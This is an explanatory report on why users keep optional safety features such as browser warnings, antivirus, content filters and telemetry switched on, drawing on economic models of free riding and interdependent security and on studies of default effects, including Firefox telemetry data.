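# When users voluntarily keep safety features switched on

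## What it means to keep a safety feature on by choice

Many safety features in everyday software are optional. People can usually turn off or bypass antivirus scanners, browser warnings, content filters and the approval prompts of AI agents (programs in which an AI model runs commands and changes files for its user). The person who can do this is often the person the feature protects.

The warnings about unsafe sites in Chrome, Google's browser, are a typical case. Google keeps a list of suspected phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords, and sites that spread malware, or harmful software. When a user tries to open a page on the list, Chrome shows a red warning headed "Dangerous site". The user can turn back, or can load the page by selecting "Details" and then "Visit this unsafe site". Google's help page *Manage warnings about unsafe sites* gives these steps and also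 describes how to turn the warnings off altogether, by choosing "No protection (not recommended)" in the security settings.

Nobody checks whether people keep the warnings on their home computers switched on, or whether they heed them. If they do, something other than compulsion must be the reason. It might be the design of the warning, the effort of finding the setting, a reward, or the user's own wish for protection. Which of these works, and for how long, is an empirical question.

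Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, a field study of browser warnings, explain that browser makers let users override a warning because the list of flagged pages is occasionally wrong. Blocking the page outright would be simpler, but browsers show an error page with no way through only when they are certain of an attack.

### Terms

A safety feature is a part of a product that reduces the chance or severity of harm to the user or others, and that the user can switch off or override. A car's seat belt fits this definition, but its crumple zone does not because the driver can't turn it off.

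The default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, calls it "a pre-selected choice option". An opt-out feature is on until the user turns it off, and an opt-in feature is off until the user turns it on. These labels describe only how a feature starts, so the same feature can be opt-in at one time and opt-out at another. For example, Chrome has a setting that warns users before they connect to a site over HTTP, the older, unencrypted web protocol, instead of the encrypted HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Google launched the setting as an opt-in in 2022. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October 2026 that Google had extended it to all users by default. Users could turn the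 setting on before then and can turn it off now, so the main change was to the default.

A default can also be the middle option. Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome* lists three levels for the "Dangerous site" warnings. Standard protection is the default, and users can switch up to Enhanced protection or down to "No protection".

Friction is the lost time, interruption, reduced performance or blocked work that a safety feature imposes on its user. A false alarm, meaning a warning or block when there was no danger, adds friction without protection. Designers can often reduce friction by giving up some protection. Most Chrome users still come across HTTP sites regularly, and Thompson and colleagues judged that a warning on every such visit would be quite disruptive. So Chrome asks once per site, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission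 prompt*, reports that it asks again only if the user hasn't visited the site for at least two weeks. By default it also skips private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, where an attacker would have to be on the same local network. Both exemptions give up some protection to reduce the number of prompts, presumably because the designers expect users who see fewer prompts to be less likely to turn the feature off.

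In this report, telemetry is data that software sends to its maker about use and faults. Enforcement is a law, employer, parent or technical lock that stops the user from switching a feature off.

### From a free switch to a lock

Safety features are enforced to different degrees, and one content filter can illustrate most of them. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has a setting that makes its answers more cautious about graphic violence, sexual roleplay, extreme dieting and similar topics. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, an adult with a personal account can switch it on or off. A teenager cannot switch it off, but a parent with a linked account may be able to. In a school or employer's workspace, an administrator can lock the setting for everyone.

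Consent arrangements vary in how strictly they limit changes to safety settings. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts* explains that users under 16 need a parent's permission to make their default protections less strict. They do not need permission to make them stricter. ChatGPT's parental controls are looser. A linked teenager cannot change the settings that the parent manages, but OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that either of them can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent is notified and loses control of those settings. The teenager still cannot turn off the filter on sensitive content, because that lock belongs to the teen account and not to the link. The other settings stay in place mostly because the teenager expects to have to discuss any unlinking with the parent.

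Windows gives users a mostly free choice about whether to keep its antivirus program on. A user with administrator rights can turn off the program's real-time protection, which scans files as the user opens or downloads them. But Microsoft designed the protection to come back on by itself after a short while, so the user can't keep it off with that switch.

Google's *Chrome Enterprise Security Configuration Guide* (2024) describes two separate policies that employers can use to lock Chrome's warnings. One stops employees from turning the feature off, and Google expects them to notice no other difference. The other removes the option to click past a warning. This has a visible drawback, because employees can no longer reach a harmless site that Google has misclassified. An employer who sets only the first policy guarantees that warnings appear but lets each employee decide whether to obey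 them.

### How protection ends

Switching the feature off is the most obvious way. It takes one decision, and the decision usually holds until somebody reverses it.

Protection can also lapse without any decision. New computers often come with a trial version of an antivirus program that is free for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the owner doesn't then pay, the program stops receiving updates about new threats but keeps running, so the owner may well believe that nothing has changed. Microsoft's *Your Antivirus protection has expired. So what?* reports, using data from 2014, that computers in this state were only slightly better protected than computers with no security software.

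A user can also leave the feature on but override it every time it gets in the way. Each override is a decision about one page or file. Someone who clicks past every warning is about as exposed as someone who has switched the warnings off, but is interrupted more often and can reconsider each time.

Checking the settings reveals only the first of these. A lapsed program is still installed and running, and overrides appear only in a log of the user's actions.

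A setting can also be on while the protection is missing. In Windows, a user can exclude a file, folder, file type or program from real-time scanning, or add a detected threat to a list of allowed threats, after which the antivirus takes no action against it. If someone excludes the folder where all downloads arrive, real-time protection stays switched on but no longer checks the files that most need it. Microsoft recommends excluding a single file or folder as safer than turning the whole scanner off, which seems right because fewer files go unchecked. But exclusions make the switch a less reliable sign of how protected the user is. The switch can also understate protection, because scheduled scans continue when real-time protection is off.

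Sometimes a safety feature fails because of its design, even though no user has switched it off. Before the change of 2026, Chrome's main warning about HTTP was a small "Not Secure" label in the address bar. DeBlasio and colleagues list three flaws in it. Users could overlook the label, Chrome had no chance to show it during a brief redirect from one address to another, and it appeared only after the connection had already exposed the user's data.

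### Who benefits

Antivirus software mainly protects the computer's owner. It also protects others to some extent, because an infected machine can spread malware or help attack other machines. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of one person's choice that falls on other people. An owner who thinks only of their own risk will ignore it.

Chrome's Enhanced protection sends Google the addresses of the sites a user visits, with small samples of page content and system information, so that it can warn about dangers that are not yet on any list. Google states that this improves security for the user and for "everyone on the web". The user therefore gives up some privacy partly for the benefit of strangers.

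Most of the benefit of ordinary telemetry goes to people other than the user who sends it. *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (2023), an essay on a proposed system for the programming language Go, argues for telemetry on the grounds that maintainers need to know how people use their software and whether it works in order to decide what to fix. Users who send reports give up some privacy now, but the better software comes later, and they would get it even if they had sent nothing. How much privacy they give up also depends on how many others take part, because a maker who needs a fixed number of reports must ask each participant more often when there are fewer of them. Telemetry is a safety feature only indirectly, through the faults it helps to find. Switching it off can be reasonable, and low participation is not by itself evidence that users are careless.

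One person may control a content filter that protects another. When a parent manages ChatGPT's filter for a teenager, the teenager gets both the protection and the blocked answers. The parent would probably keep the filter on more readily than the teenager would, because it never blocks the parent's own answers.

### Measuring whether a feature stays on

Four rates recur in the research. The opt-in rate is the share of users who turn on a feature that was initially off, and the opt-out rate is the share who turn off a feature that was initially on. The retention rate is the share of users with a feature on at the start who still have it on later. The click-through rate is the share of displayed warnings that users override to continue. All four rates depend heavily on which users or warnings are counted in the denominator.

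A hypothetical browser has 1,000 users and has warnings on by default. Over a year, only 200 of them see a warning. Of those, 120 see one warning each and turn back, and 40 see one each and click through. The other 40 have a favourite site that triggers a warning. Each of them clicks through it ten times, after which 20 lose patience and turn warnings off. In the same year, 100 users who never saw a warning switch to another browser.

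| What is counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings clicked through, out of warnings shown | 440 of 560 | 79% |
| People who ever clicked through, out of people who saw a warning | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| People who ever clicked through, out of all users | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |
| People who switched warnings off, out of people who saw one | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| People who switched warnings off, out of all users | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
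| People with warnings still on, out of all original users | 880 of 1,000 | 88% |
| People with warnings still on, out of those who kept the browser | 880 of 900 | 98% |

A critic could report that users override 79% of warnings, the browser's maker could report that 98% of its users keep warnings on, and both would be correct. The 79% figure comes mostly from 40 people, who account for 400 of the 560 warnings.

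The click-through rate also depends on how the browser treats repeat visits. If the browser stored each approval, the 40 regulars would see one warning each, and the rate would fall from 79% to 40% even though everybody still visited the same sites. Akhawe and Felt raise this problem when comparing Firefox and Chrome, with the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. This user would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox, which stored approvals by default at the time, and 90% in Chrome, which did not.

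Suppose the same browser had shipped with its warnings off, 50 of the 1,000 users had turned them on, and 45 of those still had them on a year later. The retention rate would be 90%, slightly higher than the 88% above. But a retention rate covers only the people who had the feature on to begin with, and in this case only 45 users would have the warnings on after a year, compared with 880 in the opt-out version.

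The number of people who had the choice may be unknown. The Go essay says its opt-in rate can't be measured precisely because the maintainers can see nothing about the people who declined. Browser studies that rely on telemetry have a related weakness. Akhawe and Felt could observe only users who shared their data, and they suspected that these users click through warnings more readily than others.

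Not every click-through is a failure, because a user who proceeds past a warning may have ignored it or may have correctly judged it a false alarm. The distinction hardly matters for phishing and malware warnings, since nearly all of them are correct and the ideal click-through rate is close to zero. It matters much more for the warnings a browser shows when it cannot verify a site's identity, because a legitimate site with a badly configured server can trigger them. Some experts want users to turn back even then, so that site owners have a reason to fix their servers. Others want the warning to give users enough information to recognise a false alarm and proceed. Akhawe and Felt also aim for a click-through rate of zero here, but they hold browser makers partly responsible for reaching it by reducing false alarms.

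### When a feature counts as stable

A retention rate shows how many users have kept a feature on at one point in time, and it can be high only because nothing has yet given them a reason to open the settings. Many people leave a setting alone because changing it takes effort, not because they prefer it. Roughly, a user leaves a feature on while the bother of keeping it is smaller than its apparent value plus the effort of switching it off. Retention is stable only if the feature stays on as users gain experience with it, as its friction changes and as alternatives appear.

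Experience can make a user more or less likely to keep a safety feature on, since the user may learn that its warnings are usually right or usually wrong. Friction also changes for reasons outside the user's control. Google could make its HTTP warning the default only because most of the web had already moved to HTTPS, and it expects the warnings to become rarer still. An update that slowed a virus scanner down would increase friction. Pogorelec reports Google's statement that Chrome is the first browser to enable the HTTP warning by default for everyone. An annoyed user therefore has the alternative of switching browsers, and a user who does so isn't counted among those who turned the warning off.

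The end of enforcement is a harder test of whether users want a safety feature. When OpenAI identifies the holder of a teen account as 18 or older, ChatGPT's filter for sensitive content turns off automatically, and the new adult can turn it back on in the settings. The filter stops being mandatory and stops being the default at the same time, so only people who want it enough to find the setting will have it.

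## Economic models of leaving protection on

Economists have modelled the main factors that affect whether users leave a safety feature on: its value to the user, its value to other people, and the time it takes. Their models explain why users might keep protection they would rather not have or turn off protection that benefits everyone.

### One user and one setting

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A safety feature prevents harm worth b dollars a year to its user and e dollars a year to other people. It interrupts the user n times a year, and each interruption costs the user c dollars. The user looks T years ahead. Finding and changing the setting has a one-time cost of s dollars.

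If the feature starts on, it costs the user nc − b a year on balance. The user leaves it on as long as the total over the horizon is no more than the effort of switching it off:

T(nc − b) ≤ s

If the feature starts off, the user turns it on only if the gain over the horizon covers the same effort:

T(b − nc) ≥ s

For everyone combined, the feature is worth having if b + e ≥ nc. The switching cost s does not appear because the question is whether the maker should ship the feature switched on.

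Let b = 4, e = 10, c = 0.05, T = 2 and s = 15. For someone who values their time at $15 an hour, an interruption then takes 12 seconds and changing the setting takes an hour. An hour is a long time to change one setting, but it includes finding out that the setting exists.

At 200 interruptions a year, the feature costs the user $10 and brings them $4 in benefits. The user loses $6 a year, or $12 over two years, which is below the $15 threshold for switching it off, so the feature stays on by inertia. Society still gains, because the total benefit of $14 a year exceeds the $10 cost. At 400 interruptions, the user loses $16 a year, or $32 over two years, and switches the feature off. Society is also better off without it at that point, since it costs $20 a year and its total benefit is still $14.

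| Interruptions a year | User's choice if the feature starts on | Worth having for the user alone | Worth having for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 | Keeps it on | Yes | Yes |
| 81 to 230 | Keeps it on by inertia | No | Yes |
| 231 to 280 | Switches it off | No | Yes |
| More than 280 | Switches it off | No | No |

Between 231 and 280 interruptions, the user makes a sensible choice on their own account and strangers lose by it.

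If the same feature is off by default, this user never turns it on. Even with no interruptions, the gain over two years is worth $8, less than the $15 value of the effort to turn it on. So among people with identical preferences, a maker could see everyone keep the feature when it is on by default and no one turn it on when it is off by default.

Suppose that each interruption comes with a "don't ask again" button, as approval prompts in AI coding agents often do. The button cuts s to zero. At 200 interruptions, keeping the feature on loses the user $12 and switching it off takes no effort, so the user switches it off. Users now keep the feature on only up to 80 interruptions a year. An interruption therefore adds cost and can also make the feature easier to switch off. A designer who considers only the cost will expect users to keep the feature on much longer than they do. A narrower exemption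 removes less protection. When Chrome remembers a user's approval of one HTTP site, n falls and the warnings for all other sites stay on.

Inertia also depends on a short horizon. With T = 3, the loss at 200 interruptions is $18, so the user switches the feature off even without the button.

### Herley's arithmetic

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) estimated b and nc for common security advice and concluded that users who ignore the advice are behaving rationally. The paper covers tasks such as checking web addresses for signs of phishing, not safety switches. But following advice and putting up with an interrupting feature both take up the user's time, so the same calculation applies.

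Suppose a share p of users fall victim to some attack each year, each victim suffers harm H, and a piece of advice lowers p by Δp. Herley argues that the advice is worth following only if it costs the user less than Δp × H. He complains that security experts usually check only that Δp is above zero, which is true of nearly any advice. They also tend to describe the worst case. A victim's harm is 1/p times the average user's, so for a rare attack it can be hundreds of times larger.

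Herley uses an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim to phishing in a year, and he supposes that each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user then loses 2.22 minutes a year (0.0037 × 600 minutes), so even advice that eliminated phishing would be worth following only if it took less than 0.4 seconds a day. If checking addresses takes one minute a day, it takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long as the average user loses to phishing. Herley values the time of 180 million American adults online at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. At that rate, a minute a day from each of them is worth $15.9 billion a year, and the victims' clean-up time is worth $96 million.

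Following the advice still isn't worth users' time when stolen money is counted. Herley puts direct phishing losses in the US at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per adult online. At the minimum wage, that pays for about 2.7 minutes of a user's time. Users don't bear most of this loss, because banks generally refund it, and US rules cap a customer's liability at $50 if the customer reports the theft within two days. In the model above, much of what looks like b is therefore e, a benefit to the bank.

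Herley's most extreme case is warnings about website certificates, the files a browser uses to check a site's identity. He could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites mostly didn't use certificates at the time, so they triggered no error, and almost all the warnings users saw came from legitimate sites with faulty certificates. If p is close to zero, heeding the warnings is worth almost no effort to the user.

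Herley adds that users' effort is a shared resource. Everyone who writes security advice draws on the same limited attention, and because none of them bears the burden, they overuse it, much as villagers overgraze a common pasture. The US government's computer emergency team alone published 51 security tips, each at least a page long. Safety features presumably draw on the same attention, so a user with five features that interrupt is likely to have less patience for each than a user with one.

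I would be wrong to read this as a case against all protection, and Herley doesn't make one.

Herley's figures measure the harm that remains while existing protections are running. That harm is the most that new advice could prevent, but it is a poor guide to how much an existing feature prevents, since losses might be far higher if everyone turned the feature off. His calculations also assume a daily task that everyone has to do. A warning that appears only on suspected phishing pages takes time only from people who have probably met a danger, and Herley himself recommends targeting users at risk. Chrome's phishing warnings, nearly all of which are correct, should easily prevent enough harm to justify the time they take, while a feature that interrupts everyone every day to prevent a rare harm probably won't.

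### Free riding

Herley adds up costs and benefits across the whole population, but each user decides based on their own share. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) models a shared system whose reliability depends on several people's efforts. Each person chooses an effort x, which costs k per unit, and receives a value v if the system works. The chance that it works, P(F), rises with the combined effort F, so each person's expected payoff is v × P(F) − kx. The outcome depends on how individual efforts combine into F.

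Suppose Ann and Ben share a home network. If each were its only user, Ann would want to spend five hours a year securing it and Ben three.

In Varian's "total effort" case, F is the sum of the two efforts. Ann works five hours and Ben does nothing, because after five hours another one is worth less to Ben than it costs him. If Ben worked two hours, Ann would cut back to three. In general, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. The total is too low, because Ann ignores what her work is worth to Ben. She may also be the wrong person to do it, if Ben could do the same job at lower cost.

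In the "weakest link" case, F is the smaller of the two efforts. Neither Ann nor Ben gains by working more than the other, so they work equal hours. The person with the lower ratio of benefit to cost sets the upper limit, which here is three hours. Both working three hours is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own choice, but so is both working two hours, or none.

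In the "best shot" case, F is the larger of the two efforts. Again Ann does everything and Ben free rides.

Real safety features resemble all three models. Telemetry is close to total effort, since each report adds to the total. A network on which one infected machine can reach all the others is closer to weakest link. Chrome's Enhanced protection partly resembles best shot, because a single user who visits a new phishing page may give Google enough information to warn everyone else. Having 90% of users keep a feature on is therefore plenty for a best-shot system but may be useless for a weakest-link one.

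Varian also finds that group size affects reliability when people value reliability equally but differ in how hard they find the work. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work easy, which makes a total-effort system more reliable. It is also more likely to include someone who finds the work very hard, which makes a weakest-link system less reliable.

When protection depends on total effort, Varian proposes fining the person who could have prevented the failure most cheaply, with the fine equal to what the others lost. When it depends on the weakest link, everybody has to do their part, so he proposes a standard of care and makes anyone who falls short of it pay. Both remedies are forms of enforcement and require someone to establish afterward who did what.

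### When a neighbour's choice changes the value of protection

Varian's users choose how much effort to make. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study a yes-or-no choice, which is closer to turning a feature on or off. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening removes the risk from bags the airline checks in itself, but not from bags transferred from other airlines. Similarly, a networked computer that blocks attacks from outside can still catch a virus from a neighbouring machine.

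In their worked example, an unprotected party has a 20% chance of causing its own loss (p), and an unprotected neighbour has a 10% chance of passing a loss on to it (q). The loss (L) is 1,000 and protection costs 185. The expected costs are:

| | B protects | B does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| **A does not protect** | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

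If B protects, A should too, because A's expected cost is 185 with protection and 200 without it. If B does not protect, A should not either, because A's expected cost is 285 with protection and 280 without it. A's best choice depends on B's because the loss can happen only once. Removing A's own risk is worth 200 if B is protected, but only 180 if B is unprotected, because there is then a 10% chance that B's failure would have ruined A anyway.

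There are thus two equilibria, one in which both parties protect and one in which neither does. Both would rather pay 185 than 280, but neither can bring this about alone. This happens whenever the cost of protection lies between pL(1 − q), here 180, and pL, here 200. Below 180, each party protects itself whatever the other does. Above 200, neither does, even though both might be better off if they did. At a cost of 230, for example, both would still do better by protecting than by paying 280, but each could save 30 by dropping out. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance about the other party's intentions won't solve it.

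In the range with two equilibria, the default would matter even if changing the setting took no effort. Each party has a reason to keep protection on if it starts on for both, and to leave it off if it starts off for both.

The incentive weakens as a computer network grows, since one infected machine can harm all the others. If none of the others is protected, the most an owner should pay for protection is pL(1 − q)^(n−1), where n is now the number of machines. With the numbers above, that is 180 for two machines, about 77 for ten and about 1 for fifty. The problem is smaller for airlines, because a bomb explodes only once. With ten airlines, the figure is still about 181.

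### Tipping

Heal and Kunreuther (2004) present a more general version of the model in *Interdependent Security*. They show that when a group is stuck with no protection, persuading a few members to adopt it can sometimes lead the rest to follow.

In one example, three airlines each face a possible loss of 1,000 from a bomb. Airlines 1 and 2 can each buy protection for 85. Airline 3 would have to pay 200, and it poses the greatest danger to the others, with a 30% chance of passing a bomb to each of them. While airline 3 is unprotected, protection is worth only 63 to each of the other two, so nobody buys it. If a regulator or trade association makes airline 3 invest, the value to each of the others rises to at least 90, and both buy protection without further pressure. Expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each for airlines 1 and 2, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3. Airlines 1 and 2 could pay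 airline 3 to invest first and still be better off.

Under the paper's assumptions, the smallest group that can tip the others into adopting protection consists of the members who impose the most risk on everyone else. This group is also the cheapest to persuade. A network administrator with a limited budget would therefore do better to secure the few most connected machines than to give everyone a small subsidy.

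Tipping can occur only when protection is incomplete. A fully effective vaccine protects a person no matter what others do, so each additional vaccinated person makes vaccination less valuable to the rest. Heal and Kunreuther show that this kind of problem has only one equilibrium and cannot tip. Whether other people's protection makes a user more or less likely to keep their own depends on how many threats that protection misses. A perfect virus scanner would lead to free riding, but one that misses some infections could produce the all-or-nothing pattern.

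The incentive to buy protection also depends on whether attackers can see it. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a visible burglar alarm sends burglars to neighbouring houses, which gives the neighbours a reason to buy alarms too. They also cite research by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a concealed tracker for stolen cars. Because thieves can't tell which cars have it, LoJack deters theft in general, and owners who install it receive less than 10% of the total benefit. Most software protection is similarly invisible to attackers until they try to get past it.

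### Mandates, rebates and taxes

If users ignore the benefit to others, a software maker or government could try to change their incentives. August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, compare four policies for security patches, the updates that fix known flaws. Users can decide for themselves, be required to patch, receive a rebate for patching, or pay a tax for using the software whether or not they patch.

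A later paper, *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018), gives a simple model of the choice to patch. Each user places a value v on the software, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Patching costs everyone the same amount. An unpatched user risks a loss that grows with v. The loss also grows with u, the share of people who are unpatched, because attacks spread through unpatched machines.

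As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the software is free, patching costs 0.1, and an unpatched user's expected loss is 0.4 × u × v, where u is the share of users who don't patch and v is the value a user places on the software, spread evenly from 0 to 1. If nobody patched, everyone with v above 0.25 would want to. But if all of them did, u would fall to 0.25 and patching would no longer be worthwhile for almost anyone. The equilibrium is u = 0.5, where the half of users who value the software most apply the patch and the other half rely on them. Cutting the cost of patching to 0.025, a quarter of the original, would halve the unpatched share to 0.25 but not eliminate it, because each person who patches makes the network safer for those who don't.

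In the same example, compulsory patching lowers the average net value per person from 0.425 to 0.405. Everyone with v below 0.1 stops using the software, and many others pay for a patch that protects them from very little. Consistent with this, *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (Tunca and August, 2004), an early version of the research, found that mandatory patching generally lowers both the vendor's profit and social welfare.

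For software that people pay for, August and Tunca find that a rebate is the best of the four policies when both the security risk and the cost of patching are high. When either is low, it is best to leave users alone. For free software, a usage tax generally works best, but a rebate is better when risk and patching cost are both low. In *Using Software Security Patches*, Tunca told Government Technology that the tax works by driving away some of the users who care least about the software, who are also the least likely to patch it. For commercial vendors, he preferred a simpler solution than any of these policies, which was to spend money on making patches reliable and easy to install. This lowers the user's cost directly.

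The rankings are somewhat fragile. In the 2004 version, taxes were generally more effective than rebates, but the published version reversed this for some commercial software. The finding that mandates do badly also depends on patching being expensive, which it often is for companies that must test every update before installing it but may not be for a home user whose computer updates itself overnight.

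August and colleagues propose a different incentive, charging users for the right to refuse automatic updates. Anyone who gives up that right pays a different, typically lower price for the software. In the model of one user and one setting, this adds a recurring charge for having protection off, which inertia alone does not provide. The WannaCry attack illustrates the need for such an incentive. Microsoft released a patch for one Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the attack used that flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers that had not installed the patch.

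In their model, the charge greatly reduces the number of unpatched users and can raise the vendor's profit. It can also lower social welfare when automatic updating is cheap, partly because the vendor's prices push some people out of the market. *Designing User Incentives For Cybersecurity*, an earlier opinion article that made the same proposal, concedes that users may regard control over updates as a right and that a bad update can break their systems. It also warns that attackers might turn to flaws that have no patch yet.

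### Risk compensation

All of these models assume that users behave the same way with protection as without it. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed this for cars in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that US highway deaths would have been 20% higher without mandatory safety devices. Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to the devices by driving more dangerously, which offset virtually all of the benefit, so the rules had not reduced deaths. Some of his data suggested that car occupants were safer but pedestrians were not.

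People plausibly take more risks when they feel protected, but the increase would have to be very large to cancel the whole benefit. Suppose someone downloads ten risky files a year, each with a 2% chance of infecting the computer, and a virus scanner cuts that chance to 0.5%. Expected infections fall from 0.2 to 0.05 a year. If the user feels safer and downloads twenty files, expected infections rise to 0.1, which removes a third of the benefit. The user would have to download forty files a year to lose all of it.

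Later evidence on cars counts against a full offset. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on seat belt use from all US jurisdictions. They found that wearing seat belts reduced total traffic deaths, although by less than the government's estimate, and found no significant support for the theory that belts make people drive carelessly. The study doesn't establish how people respond to software protections such as virus scanners. Users can respond only to protection they notice, so they would probably compensate less for features that work silently.

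Compensation is not necessarily a waste for the user, who presumably benefits from the extra files. But if the extra risk falls on other people, e is smaller than it appears and could even be negative.

### What the models assume about users

The models make different predictions partly because they assume different things about what users notice and know.

| Model | Prediction | Attention | Knowledge of risk |
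|---|---|---|---|
| One user and one setting | Easier exits shorten a feature's life | The user adds up interruptions and considers the setting | The user knows what protection is worth |
| Herley | Users follow advice if it costs less than the average harm it prevents | Limited, and shared among all security tasks | Users collectively judge average harm better than experts |
| Varian | Those who care most do the work, or those who care least set the limit | Effort is costly, but nobody overlooks the choice | Everyone knows the stakes and anticipates others' efforts |
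| Kunreuther and Heal | Similar users all protect themselves or all do not | Everyone compares both options | Perfect information about risks and costs |
| August and Tunca | Some users patch and others rely on them | Everyone makes a deliberate choice | Users anticipate how many others will stay unpatched |
| Peltzman | Protected people take more risks | Users notice that they have protection | Users adjust to the change in risk |

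These models assume that users know a lot about the risks they face. At Herley's rate of 0.37% a year, an average user would fall for phishing about once in 270 years, so almost nobody can learn the risk from their own experience. Herley replies, in effect, that users are right collectively, because most ignore the advice and suffer no apparent harm. But people who paid no attention to risk would do the same, and would keep ignoring the advice if the danger rose tenfold. The fact that users reject advice that isn't worth following therefore doesn't show that they weighed the costs and benefits. Testing that requires varying the cost or the risk and seeing whether behaviour changes, as some experiments with payments have done.

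Kunreuther and Heal's model also depends on users knowing what their neighbours are doing. An airline can find out whether another airline screens its bags, and a company can inspect the machines on its network. A home user usually doesn't know whether anyone else's antivirus is on. Tipping is therefore more likely among organisations that deal with each other directly than among millions of strangers on the internet.

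## Telemetry and content filters under different defaults

If all users were identical, as in the model of one user and one setting, the default could determine what everyone does. Real users have different preferences, so changing the default affects only some of them. Researchers and companies find out how many by comparing similar people who faced the same choice with different defaults.

### The average effect of a default

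*When and why defaults influence decisions* pools 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. Pre-selecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the 38 comparisons that recorded a yes-or-no choice, the difference was about 27 percentage points.

The effect varied widely. The opt-out version clearly increased uptake in 46 comparisons, made no clear difference in ten and reduced uptake in two. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, and they had more influence when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had and would lose. A safety feature that is on by default probably benefits from both, because users can assume that the maker recommends it and that turning it off means losing something.

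Journals may prefer studies that found an effect, which would inflate the average. The analysis tested for this and found, if anything, the opposite. Eight studies seemed to be missing, and filling in estimates for them raised the average to 0.80. But such tests can mislead when results vary so much.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) applied a newer correction to a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. The evidence was about evenly balanced between some average effect and none. The category also covers other ways of arranging options,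 so this result doesn't directly correct the 0.68 figure, but it is a reason to suspect that 0.68 is too high.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide large real effects. The correction is based on the assumption that the true effects of different nudges are spread symmetrically around their average. If that average is near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the observed estimates are positive. The mismatch could exist because many negative results went unpublished, as the correction implies. It could also be that most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

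Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 among the positive results. Leaving out the negative results almost inevitably raises the average, so this number is less impressive than it looks. It also estimates that about 72% of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat. This is more persuasive, since it would be very unlikely if nudges in general had no effect.

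Defaults also seem to matter less when people have to give an answer. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White (2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when there was no default and everyone had to choose. Most participants were willing to donate, but the opt-in version missed nearly half of them.

### Firefox telemetry

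Mozilla has set telemetry in its Firefox browser both off and on by default, for some years using different defaults in different versions at the same time. Besides the ordinary release, it offered a nearly finished Beta and two early test versions, Aurora and Nightly. An early planning page, *Program Management/Programs/Telemetry/Improve Opt-in*, put participation at about 2% in all four versions while telemetry was opt-in. Mozilla wanted close to 100% in Aurora and Nightly, so it planned to turn telemetry on by default in those two.

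Some of the 98% who did not opt in may never have seen the request to take part, because it could disappear quickly or open in a browser tab they weren't looking at. In Mozilla's *Track telemetry uptake on beta + release once the new FHR UI*, the record of a 2013 engineering discussion, an analyst points out that a true opt-in rate would count only people who had seen the request.

The same analyst found telemetry enabled in 6.2% of Beta installations, where it was still opt-in, and in 88% of Nightly installations, where it was opt-out. In late 2013, the share was between 88% and 95% in Aurora and Nightly.

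The default almost certainly accounts for most of this gap, though part of it could come from the users, since people who install test versions are probably keener to help Mozilla. Nightly had attracted the same kind of people when only about 2% of them took part. The 2% may be too low if Mozilla inferred it from the number of reports it received, because that method had given 0.92% for Beta shortly before the direct count gave 6.2%. Raising the 2% in the same proportion gives about 13%, which is still far below 88%.

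The mismatch between 0.92% and 6.2% may also mean that telemetry was on in many copies that sent nothing useful. One engineer suspected that Mozilla was losing a lot of data, although the analyst warned against comparing two figures with such different origins. A clearer case came in spring 2013, when daily reports from Beta fell from about 700,000 to 180,000. An engineer attributed the fall to a side effect of other work on the software, not to users changing their minds.

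Mozilla made telemetry opt-out in the ordinary release too with Firefox 42, in 2015.

### The users missing from the data

In 2018, Mozilla still didn't know how many Firefox users had telemetry turned off. It believed that a large majority of copies sent data but had no way to check (Mozilla, 2018). Some users had opted out themselves, while others worked for organisations that installed Firefox with telemetry already off.

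Users who don't send telemetry may differ from those who do. Suppose that 5% of the people who send telemetry use a certain feature. If 90% of all users send telemetry, the share among everyone must lie between 4.5%, if none of the other users use the feature, and 14.5%, if all of them do. If only 2% send telemetry, the share could be anywhere between 0.1% and 98.1%. A maker that doesn't know its participation rate can't calculate this range. A higher participation rate narrows the range, but more reports from the same participants don't. Mozilla's planning page had estimated that opt-in data would need 80–90% participation to answer a wide variety of questions.

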